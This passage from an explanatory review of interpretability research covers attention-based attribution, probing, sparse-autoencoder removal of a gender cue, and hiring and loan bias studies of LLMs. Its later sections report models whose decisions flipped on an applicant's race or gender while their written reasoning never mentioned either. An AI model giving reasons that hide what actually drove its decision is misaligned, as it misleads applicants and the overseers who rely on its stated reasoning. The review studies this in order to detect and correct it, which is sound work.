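In a second test, the researchers multiplied the attention output in six models by 0.8 or 1.2, after predicting how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero and most were smaller than predicted. If the theory only described existing curves, there would be no particular reason to expect its predictions to have the right direction.

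The theory ignores the feed-forward parts and normalisation, and its proofs about the competing forces assume that later positions draw on later tokens, which the averaged attention patterns satisfied almost exactly. These assumptions do not guarantee a U-shape, and the paper includes a three-token counterexample in which the middle token has the most influence. Chowdhury objects that the λ values come from trained models, so the theory cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of training. The good fit isn't circular, because λ is estimated without measuring influence, but Chowdhury is right that this leaves the origin of the λ values open. In the RoPE models A, like λ, also comes from the trained network, whereas in the ALiBi models it contains only the mask and the distance penalty.

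Researchers still dispute how much of the drop in accuracy results from architecture. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the label of an item in a list of eight. When the relevant item's position was random in the training data, deeper networks favoured early positions and no U-shaped accuracy curve appeared. The curve appeared only when the training data favoured the first and last positions and the network had a positional encoding. According to Rahimi and colleagues, Salvatore and colleagues also attribute the curve largely to the retrieval demands of training. But the basic design of Wu and colleagues' networks had no residual connections, which the other two theories use to explain the influence of the end of the prompt. The results are also compatible, since a U-shaped influence curve may make the middle harder to use without determining how well a trained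 model uses it.

### Attention weights as evidence of influence

Jain and Wallace (2019) and Serrano and Smith (2019) found evidence that attention weights do not show what influenced a model's answer, so reading the weights may not be a sound way to check its citations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace's paper, *Attention is not Explanation*, with *Attention is not not Explanation*, which argues that whether attention is an explanation depends on how one defines explanation. Serrano and Smith also found that gradients predict the effect of removing an attention weight better than the weight itself does.

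Rahimi and colleagues therefore measured the influence of each position without relying on attention weights, in four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They slid a window of ten words over eight texts, so that every word passed through all ten positions and differences between words cancelled out. For each layer, they computed how much the vector at each position contributed to predicting the next word.

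If position made no difference, the last two words would have 20% of the influence. They had 30% to 40% in early layers, and in the final layer the last word alone had almost all of it. The influence of the first words peaked in early layers and then declined. Shuffling the words of a text hardly changed the curves (correlations were above 0.99), so the curves do not depend on meaning. The suppression of the middle was clearer with 50-word windows.

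These results do not necessarily contradict the theories in which depth favours the beginning, because those theories trace influence back to the original tokens, while Rahimi and colleagues measured the importance of each position within a given layer. By a late layer, the vector at the last position may already contain information from the beginning of the text, so the rise in recency does not show that early words have ceased to matter. In the final layer, the concentration is nearly unavoidable because the model computes its prediction from the last position alone. Rahimi and colleagues did not compare attention weights with influence, but they cite a 2021 study of BERT in which Pascual and colleagues did. That study found a significant mismatch, which Pascual and colleagues attributed to the mixing of information across layers.

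Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found a way to make attention weights useful. They define a passage as influential if removing it makes the model less likely to produce the same answer. Their method, AT2, gives every attention head h a coefficient θ(h) and scores a passage s by

score(s) = sum over h of θ(h) × weight(h, s)

where weight(h, s) is the attention that head h pays to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.6 and passage B a weight of 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging the heads ranks A first, with 0.35 against 0.20. If removals show that the first head is a poor guide and it gets a coefficient of 0.1, while the second gets 1, the scores become 0.16 and 0.31, and B ranks first.

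To find the coefficients, the researchers ran the model on 2,000 prompts, 32 times each, removing a random half of the text each time. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted how the probability of the answer changed. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run, whereas a method that removes passages afresh for each answer needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy.

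In one example, a model answered that a football player's shortest field goal was 21 yards and listed the distances of his three field goals. One head attended to the three distances in the text, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, but AT2 gave high scores to the relevant tokens. In tests on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effect of removing passages about as well as methods that removed passages separately for every answer. Average attention did particularly poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned on general instructions also worked on summarisation and question answering.

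So attention weights contain evidence about influence, but finding the heads that provide it requires removing parts of the prompt. AT2's scores can also improve answers to long prompts. On HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages from a larger collection, models answered much better when they received only those two. Discarding the passages with low AT2 scores and asking again also improved the answers.

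### Checking a model's citations

A model's citation can mean that a passage supports the claim, or that the model used the passage to produce the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separate these two meanings and note that citations for generated claims usually have the first. Suppose a prompt contains a press release at the beginning and an annual report in the middle, and both give 1998 as the year a factory opened. The model answers "1998" and cites the annual report. The citation is correct and helps the reader, but it is wrong as a self-report if the model took the year from the press release.

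Removing passages can distinguish the two. The tester removes the cited passages, measures how much the probability of the answer falls, and compares this with the fall after removing the same number of other passages. If removing two cited passages barely lowers that probability but removing two others makes the answer unlikely, the citations missed what the model relied on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this measure to grade attribution methods, and it would work equally well for a model's own list of citations.

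Removing one passage at a time could give the wrong verdict in the factory example. The model can still find the year in the other passage, so both would seem irrelevant. If the tester instead removes each passage at random in half the trials, both are missing in a quarter of them. Suppose the model gives the right year whenever at least one passage remains and never otherwise. It then succeeds in every trial that contains the annual report and in half of those that don't, so the report and the press release each have a measured effect of 50 percentage points. The model may also have learned the year in training, in which case no removal changes the answer and an accurate self-report would cite neither passage.

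Even citations that pass this test would not establish that the model has privileged access. An outsider with the question, the documents and the answer could often pick the influential passage by looking for mentions of 1998. Position effects allow a harder test, because they can make one of two equally relevant passages matter more. The tester could swap the press release and the annual report, use removals to find which one the answer depended on in each order, and ask the model each time which one it had used. The model would have to do better than an outsider who knows about the U-shaped curve and guesses the passage at the beginning.

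The AT2 experiments compared attribution methods and did not grade the models' own citations. The theories of position bias and the layer-by-layer measurements also did not involve asking models what they had attended to. Answers to that question would be hard to grade, because different attention heads attend to different parts of a prompt (Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 1,024 heads) and there is no single right answer. A tester could instead ask, "Which passage would have changed your answer if it had been missing?" and grade the reply by removing that passage and running the model again.

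## An occupation classifier that relied on gender

A tester can delete a passage from a prompt to see whether an answer depended on it, but some cues are spread across the text. A biography conveys its subject's gender through names, pronouns and many smaller details, so swapping the pronouns may leave the other signs in place. Researchers have therefore looked for gender in a model's activations and tried to remove it there.

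A common test case is Bias in Bios, a 2019 collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used it to create an especially hard task. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The training data included only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It output only a label, so there was no self-report to check.

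On the balanced test set, the classifier's answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender (counting "nurse" as "female") 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. Averaged over the two professions, a woman was 75 percentage points more likely than a man to be labeled "nurse". This gap is the skew D, except that it compares different people instead of two versions of one biography, so it may partly reflect other differences between the men's and women's texts.

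### What a probe's accuracy means

This classifier is itself a probe. To train one, a researcher runs each biography through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and records an activation h. The probe has a weight for every dimension of h, which together form a vector w, and a constant b. It computes

probability of "nurse" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If w·h + b is 2, the probability is 0.88, and if it is −2, the probability is 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log(probability of the right label), and the researcher then measures accuracy on biographies the probe has not seen. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50%. Much higher accuracy means that a flat boundary in activation space separates most of the two groups, but it does not show which difference between them the boundary follows. In the training set of male professors and female nurses,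 the labels "nurse" and "woman" apply to exactly the same biographies, so a profession probe and a gender probe would be identical.

A probe can also score well by memorising. Much of the early work on probing concerned grammar, such as predicting whether a word is a noun or a verb. A probe might simply learn that "walk" goes with "verb", to take an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Then

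selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Low selectivity means that the probe may be succeeding by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

Later papers disputed how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best solution to that task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) described a probe that was 94.3% accurate on the real task and 74.5% on the control. It was the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. Selectivity is based on the assumption that the activations contain nothing about the random tags, but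 they usually identify the word, which determines its tag. An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this measure stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe's selectivity does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Elazar and co-authors introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test this. They trained a probe for a property, removed the probe's direction from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could find the property. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed, and found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to the size of the change. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept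 Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traces this repeated removal to work by Ravfogel and colleagues in 2020. The same kind of removal can also correct a skew, and researchers have since edited demographic directions in large models.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, p for profession and g for gender, and two classifiers, A and B, weight them differently. A positive score means "nurse".

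| Biography | p | g | A: 3p + 0.5g | A with g removed | B: p + 3g | B with g removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 1 | −1 | 2.5 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Female professor | −1 | 1 | −2.5 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Male professor | −1 | −1 | −3.5 | −3 | −4 | −1 |

A probe that reads g identifies gender correctly in all four rows. Removing g from classifier A changes none of its predictions, although gender shifts A's scores slightly and could change the prediction in a borderline case. Removing g from classifier B changes two predictions, both of which were wrong. The probe is equally accurate for A and B because it reads only the activations. A test on female nurses and male professors would not distinguish A from B either, since both classifiers get them right.

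The example assumes that the researcher knows which direction is g. A researcher whose data contains only female nurses and male professors cannot find it, because a probe trained on that data would learn the diagonal p + g. Removing that diagonal would give the two groups identical activations, erasing the information about profession along with gender. Most methods for removing an unwanted cue therefore need extra labelled data in which the cue does not always match the right answer.

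### SHIFT: removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT for cases without such data. It starts with sparse autoencoders, each of which writes an activation x as

x = f(1)v(1) + f(2)v(2) + … + b + ε

where each v(i) is a fixed direction, f(i) is the strength of feature i on the current token, b is a constant and ε is an error. Training minimises

(squared length of ε) + λ × (sum of all f(i))

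The first term favours accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive on any one token. The team trained autoencoders for the residual stream and for the attention and feed-forward outputs in every layer, each with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Reconstruction errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, which cannot be interpreted through the features.

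The next step ranks the features by their causal effect on the classifier. Let m be −log(probability of the right label). The effect of a feature is

m with the feature set to 0 − m as it was

If m rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the effect is 0.3, and the classifier was relying on the feature to get the label right. Rerunning the model for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between each feature's actual value and zero. They found 67 features with substantial effects. Ranking the features by effect could not separate gender from profession, because both were equally useful for classifying the training biographies.

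The researchers then judged by hand which of the 67 features were irrelevant to profession. For each feature, they looked at the passages from a large text collection that activated it most, and at the tokens whose probability changed most when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated words in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the linear classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

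The results on the balanced set, in per cent, were as follows. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
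| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing is an earlier method whose classifier takes as input only the activation's similarity to each concept vector in a list. SHIFT matched or beat the methods in the two rows with balanced labels, even though they had an unfair advantage. For those methods, the software selected what to remove based on how the removal affected gender accuracy in data where gender and profession were independent.

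Ablation cut the skew from 75 percentage points to 8, and retraining brought it to 4. This is strong causal evidence that the original classifier relied on the removed features. However, gender accuracy measures only the classifier's answers, so even when it is near 50%, a new probe might still detect gender in the remaining activations.

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unwanted cue in advance. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the researchers had created the confound and knew that it was gender when they judged the features. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had a harder task, because they did not know which cue to look for in dog pictures.

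### Larger models and a cheaper ranking

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M and on two larger Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also replaced the causal ranking with a regression, in a method called CircuitLasso. The regression predicts the label from the feature strengths at one layer and chooses coefficients A(i) that minimise

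prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all A(i))

The penalty sets most coefficients to zero. A person looks through the features with the largest coefficients, marks those related to gender, and zeroes them. The coefficients measure association with the label, so only zeroing the features provides causal evidence. Finding the features took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting the time a person spent interpreting them.

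| Method | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Gemma-2-9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso, no retraining | 77.5 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
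| Concept bottleneck probing | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| Probe on a few autoencoder features | 90.5 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

Without retraining, SHIFT brought gender accuracy close to 50% on both Gemma models but raised profession accuracy by only 3 and 6 points. Presumably the original classifiers had learned so much about gender that little useful information about profession was left in their weights. Retraining fixed this. On the larger model, though, the simpler baselines came within about two points of the best result, so the case for SHIFT is weaker there than on Pythia-70M. Yin and colleagues claim lower cost as their main result and treat the small gains in accuracy as a side benefit.

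### Scoring autoencoders by the cue they remove

The same task became a test of the autoencoders themselves. Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into the spurious correlation removal score:

score = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

A score of 0 means ablation did not help, and 1 means it closed the whole gap. Marks and colleagues reported profession accuracies for SHIFT without retraining that would give a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

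To automate the choice of features, the software multiplies two numbers for each feature: how strongly its direction pushes a probe towards the probe's label, and how much more active the feature is on texts with that label than on others. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet can then replace the human judge. Its agreement with human labels was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A faster version skips the judge and ranks features with a gender probe, which requires gender labels.

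*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied a suite of eight measures, including the score, to over 200 autoencoders. Most designs removed gender less well as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. One possible reason is that a large dictionary splits a concept into many narrow features, so zeroing 20 of them leaves others in place. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together.

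Scores can be much lower than in the original experiment. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) zeroed 20 gender features at one layer of Pythia-70M. For professors and nurses, a single large autoencoder scored 0.047, and the best combination of eight smaller ones scored 0.066. For architects and journalists, the best score was 0.013. Marks and colleagues had removed 55 features from across the model, chosen for their effect on the classifier. A low score may therefore reflect how many features the tester removed and where, and it does not mean that the classifier was using something other than gender.

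The score also has problems as a measure of autoencoder quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested it on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could construct a perfect dictionary. With 10 features removed, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 50 or more removed, better autoencoders tended to score worse. On a real model, two of four autoencoders scored lower as training progressed. Chanin, who was on the SAEBench team, advises against using the score. His objection is to ranking autoencoders by it, so the before-and-after accuracies in SHIFT are still evidence about that particular classifier.

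### Features that fail on shifted data

A feature's meaning may also change with the data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues in which a feature for refusing requests came from chat-formatted text and did not carry over to ordinary web text. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. He also cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

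Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem using a hypothetical translation model. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". The neuron might respond to doctors, so that the model infers gender from profession, or to men, so that the model expresses the gender given in the text. Both explanations fit every training sentence, and they predict different translations only for new sentences, such as one about a female doctor.

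A person who labels features for SHIFT faces the same ambiguity. A feature that is active on biographies of nurses might represent nursing, women, or a mixture of the two, and examples from other kinds of text may not show what it does in biographies. The experiments above used the balanced test set to confirm the labels. A lender or employer that used SHIFT because it had no balanced data could not run that check.

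### Reading a cue from the change in weights

A cue that enters during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) might be detectable without an autoencoder. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for it in the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. They use LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weight matrices alone and learns a simple correction ΔW for each. Singular value decomposition writes such a correction as a sum:

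ΔW = σ(1) u(1)v(1)ᵀ + σ(2) u(2)v(2)ᵀ + …

The terms are in order of size, so σ(1) is the largest. The largest part of the correction responds to the direction v(1) in the input and changes the output in the direction u(1).

The idea is that a cue present in every training example pushes the weights the same way each time, so the pushes add up. A varied task pushes them in many different directions. Let S be the average strength of the cue's push, M the size of the average push from the task, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread. Under the paper's assumptions, the overlap between the first pair of singular vectors and the true directions of the cue is at least

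1 − 2M / (S√r) − (a term that shrinks as the dataset grows)

If the cue is five times as strong as the task and the task covers 25 directions, then, ignoring the last term, the overlap is at least 0.92. If the task has only one direction, this lower bound falls to 0.6. If the cue is also only as strong as the task, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing.

The team then discards the first fine-tuned model and trains again, subtracting from every update its component along u(1)v(1)ᵀ. This method, GRASP, is meant to block new reliance on the cue while leaving the model's earlier knowledge intact. In one test, the team fine-tuned a small chat model on 3,407 financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning response to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The team also trained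 a larger model to write insecure code, which makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. After two passes through the data, 3.3% of coherent answers were harmful when the team had used labelled examples to find the direction, compared with none when it had used the singular vectors.

These results suggest that the singular vectors captured much of the cue, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from blocking a direction and observing the model's behaviour. The researchers also chose datasets that plausibly met their assumptions, and they knew which behaviour to measure. Singular vectors are unlabelled, so someone who didn't know the cue would still have to work out what each vector represents.

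GRASP has not been tested on Bias in Bios and looks poorly suited to it. Telling nurses from professors is simple and may involve few directions. The theory also assumes that the link between cue and task is unexpected under the original model, which makes S large. A language model has probably already been trained on many texts in which nurses are women, so the link between gender and profession may produce too small a push to stand out.

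## Hiring and loan decisions moved by details the model does not mention

A chat model that screens résumés can write out its reasons, whereas the occupation classifier output only a label. Researchers can therefore change an applicant's name and check whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention the name. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

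They took about 120 real information technology résumés and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White, male or female applicant. The model then decided whether to interview the applicant.

Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. A second forbade discrimination both against and in favour of historically disadvantaged groups, a third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of equal opportunity over several paragraphs. In a simple prompt these instructions worked, as earlier studies had found, and the average racial difference was below 2 percentage points for every model.

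Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some runs they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The table shows the models' acceptance rate for Black applicants minus their rate for White applicants, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. "With reasoning" means the model wrote a short chain of thought before deciding.

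| Model | Simple prompt | Meta details | Meta details, with reasoning | Meta details and top 10% rule, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4, or 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning) | 1.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |

The open model Mistral Small 24B had the largest average skew, at just under 12 points. Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning eliminated the skew and that the top 10% rule brought it back. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o kept more than half of its skew when it reasoned, and the Claude figures compare two different models.

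The models' leniency may explain part of the contrast between simple and realistic prompts. Gemma-2 27B accepted 95% of applicants in the simple prompt and 80% with Meta's details. If a model accepts nearly everyone, a name can change few decisions, so a difference near zero doesn't show that the model ignores names. But leniency can't explain all of the contrast. GPT-4o accepted 75% of applicants in the simple prompt and 80% when it reasoned with Meta's details, yet its skew was larger with the details.

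### The direction of the skew

Whenever a clear skew appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The skew persisted after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text, and text from General Motors and Palantir produced a skew in the same direction. Even with the instruction that forbade favouring disadvantaged groups, Gemini's acceptance rate was 10.8 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants.

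Other studies suggest that this direction is common but not universal. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models that had to choose between candidates also picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé but recommended lower pay for her.

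*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found a different pattern in anonymised résumés with subtle cultural cues. When models scored applicants and drew up a shortlist, they ranked male-associated résumés above female-associated ones in all four ethnic groups, and ranked female-associated Malay résumés last. When models compared two applicants, they ranked male-associated résumés higher only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates. The direction of the gender skew therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

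An average can hide such differences. The model in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) gave gender and ethnicity minimal weight on average, yet its scoring varied with both. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) likewise warns that a lack of significant findings does not make a model neutral.

### What the chains of thought said

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender wherever the decisions showed a significant skew. They searched by keyword and also had GPT-4o read the reasoning, and neither method found any mentions.

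They then examined Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it accepted Black applicants and women 10 to 11 points more often. The decision flipped on 63 résumés, and again the reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. One résumé described about twenty years of technical work in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, the model judged the skills transferable and recommended an interview "despite some format issues". It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing the outdated format and the government background.

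The verbalization rate was therefore zero. This alone does not show whether the model had internal information about race that it could have reported, and nobody asked it directly whether race had mattered. The researchers' attempt to remove the skew provides some evidence about whether it had such information.

### Shifting activations to a neutral midpoint

Karvonen and Marks took this method, called affine concept editing, from *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) by Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose. They applied it only to the four open models because it requires access to activations. Like a linear probe, it uses a direction in activation space, but the direction comes from simple averages.

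To find the direction for race, they ran each model on a separate set of invented decision scenarios about people whose race the text signalled. At each layer, they averaged the activations for White people and for Black people. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋. They divided the difference in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation σ,

w = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001)

and scaled w to length 1, which gives the direction u. The division is called whitening, and it keeps coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons from dominating. Suppose the averages differ by 2 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 4, and by 1 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5. After whitening, the differences are about 0.5 and 2, so the steadier coordinate contributes more to u.

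The neutral value b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings along u:

b = ½ (r₊·u + r₋·u)

While the model reads a résumé, the software replaces each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

If the two groups' averages are 4 and 1 along u, then b is 2.5. The software subtracts 1.3u from an activation that measures 3.8 along u and adds 1.8u to one that measures 0.7, so both end at 2.5. Everything perpendicular to u stays the same. The software makes this edit for race and for gender, at every token position and in every layer.

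Plain ablation would set the reading to 0, which in this example is outside the range between the two groups. In early trials, plain ablation left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on résumés with names and on anonymised résumés that hinted at race through a college. They added a line listing the applicant as an active member of the alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The table shows averages over the four instructions, all with Meta's details in the prompt. Positive numbers mean a skew towards Black applicants or applicants from the historically Black colleges. The last column shows the change in points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

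| Model | Names | Names, edited | Colleges | Colleges, edited | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The edit removed most of the skew, but some of these averages are close to zero because differences in opposite directions cancel out. For names, Mistral's remaining skew ranged from 3.2 points in favour of White applicants to 1.8 in favour of Black applicants, depending on the instruction. Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men under one instruction. The paper's statement that the remaining bias is always below 2.5% is true only of the averages.

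The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. Mistral's acceptance rate for Black applicants fell from about 45% to 33%, while its rate for White applicants stayed near 33%. Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 48% to 67% for White applicants and from 59% to 67% for Black applicants. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias. That could explain Mistral's result, but not why Gemma-3 12B's new rate for both groups was higher than its earlier rate for either. An employer who used the edit would have to check the overall acceptance rate separately.

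The results for colleges suggest that the models inferred applicants' race. If the models had responded only to a college's prestige or location, shifting activations along u should have made little difference, because u came from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. If so, removing names from résumés would not be enough to hide an applicant's race from a model.

The inference isn't certain, because u may also capture other things the models associate with race, such as social class. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit went too far and left a preference for Georgetown and Emory. The paper also doesn't report a control that shifts activations along unrelated directions, which would have shown how much of the change was a general side effect. Even so, the open models evidently had information related to race in their activations, and it affected their decisions. If the same is true of Claude Sonnet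 4, a lack of such information doesn't explain why it didn't mention race.

### Searching for skews without naming them first

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the choice of what to test in their search for what they call unverbalized biases. They count a concept as one if adding it to the input flips the model's decision significantly more often in one direction than in the other, and the model cites the concept as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

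The search starts by sorting a set of applications into ten clusters of similar texts and taking three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications and proposes concepts that might sway a decision, such as the applicant's tone or ethnicity. For each concept, o3 describes one edit that strengthens the concept and one that weakens it. The researchers do not show o3 any decisions, so it cannot simply pick out patterns in the decisions they later test. The search cannot find a skew that o3 does not propose, although a person can add concepts by hand.

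A cheaper model then writes two versions of each application. Another model rates up to 100 pairs per concept on whether they differ only in that concept. The concept stays in the search if at least 75% of the pairs are acceptable.

Before the main test, the software drops any concept that the model under test cites in more than 30% of its answers to the unedited applications. This saves money, because a model that routinely cites a concept is unlikely to meet the definition. The software tests the remaining concepts on about 200 applications, then doubles the number of applications at each stage until no applications or concepts remain.

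### McNemar's test on invented counts

Suppose a tester runs a lender's model on 2,500 pairs of applications, with these results:

| | Approved without the concept | Rejected without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the concept | 1,300 | 220 |
| Rejected with the concept | 130 | 850 |

The model approves 1,520 applications with the concept and 1,430 without it, so the skew D is 90/2,500, or 3.6 points. McNemar's test uses only the 350 pairs in which the decision flipped. If the concept made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and the tester would expect about 175 of each. The test statistic is

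(220 − 130)² / (220 + 130) = 23.1

By chance alone, a value at least this large would occur about 1.5 times in a million.

A search tests many concepts, so some will look significant by chance. At the usual 5% level, about five of every 100 concepts with no effect would. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of concepts tested, so a concept among 100 passes only if its probability is below 0.05%. The example passes easily, but it would fail with 600 flips in one direction and 510 in the other. D would still be 3.6 points, but the probability would be about 0.7%.

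Checking the results after every stage also creates more chances for a false alarm. The software therefore demands stronger evidence early on. Let z be the final cut-off, measured in standard deviations, and t the fraction of the applications used so far. The cut-off at that stage is

z / √t

For a probability of 0.05%, z is 3.48. Halfway through the applications, the cut-off is 4.92, a probability of less than one in a million. A concept that passes early needs no further testing. The software also drops a concept if its simulated chance of ever reaching significance is below 1%. Early stopping saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for the whole study.

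### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the search on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. It flagged 52 effects, with an average size of 3.4 points and a maximum of 6.0:

| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
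| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 1 | 0 |

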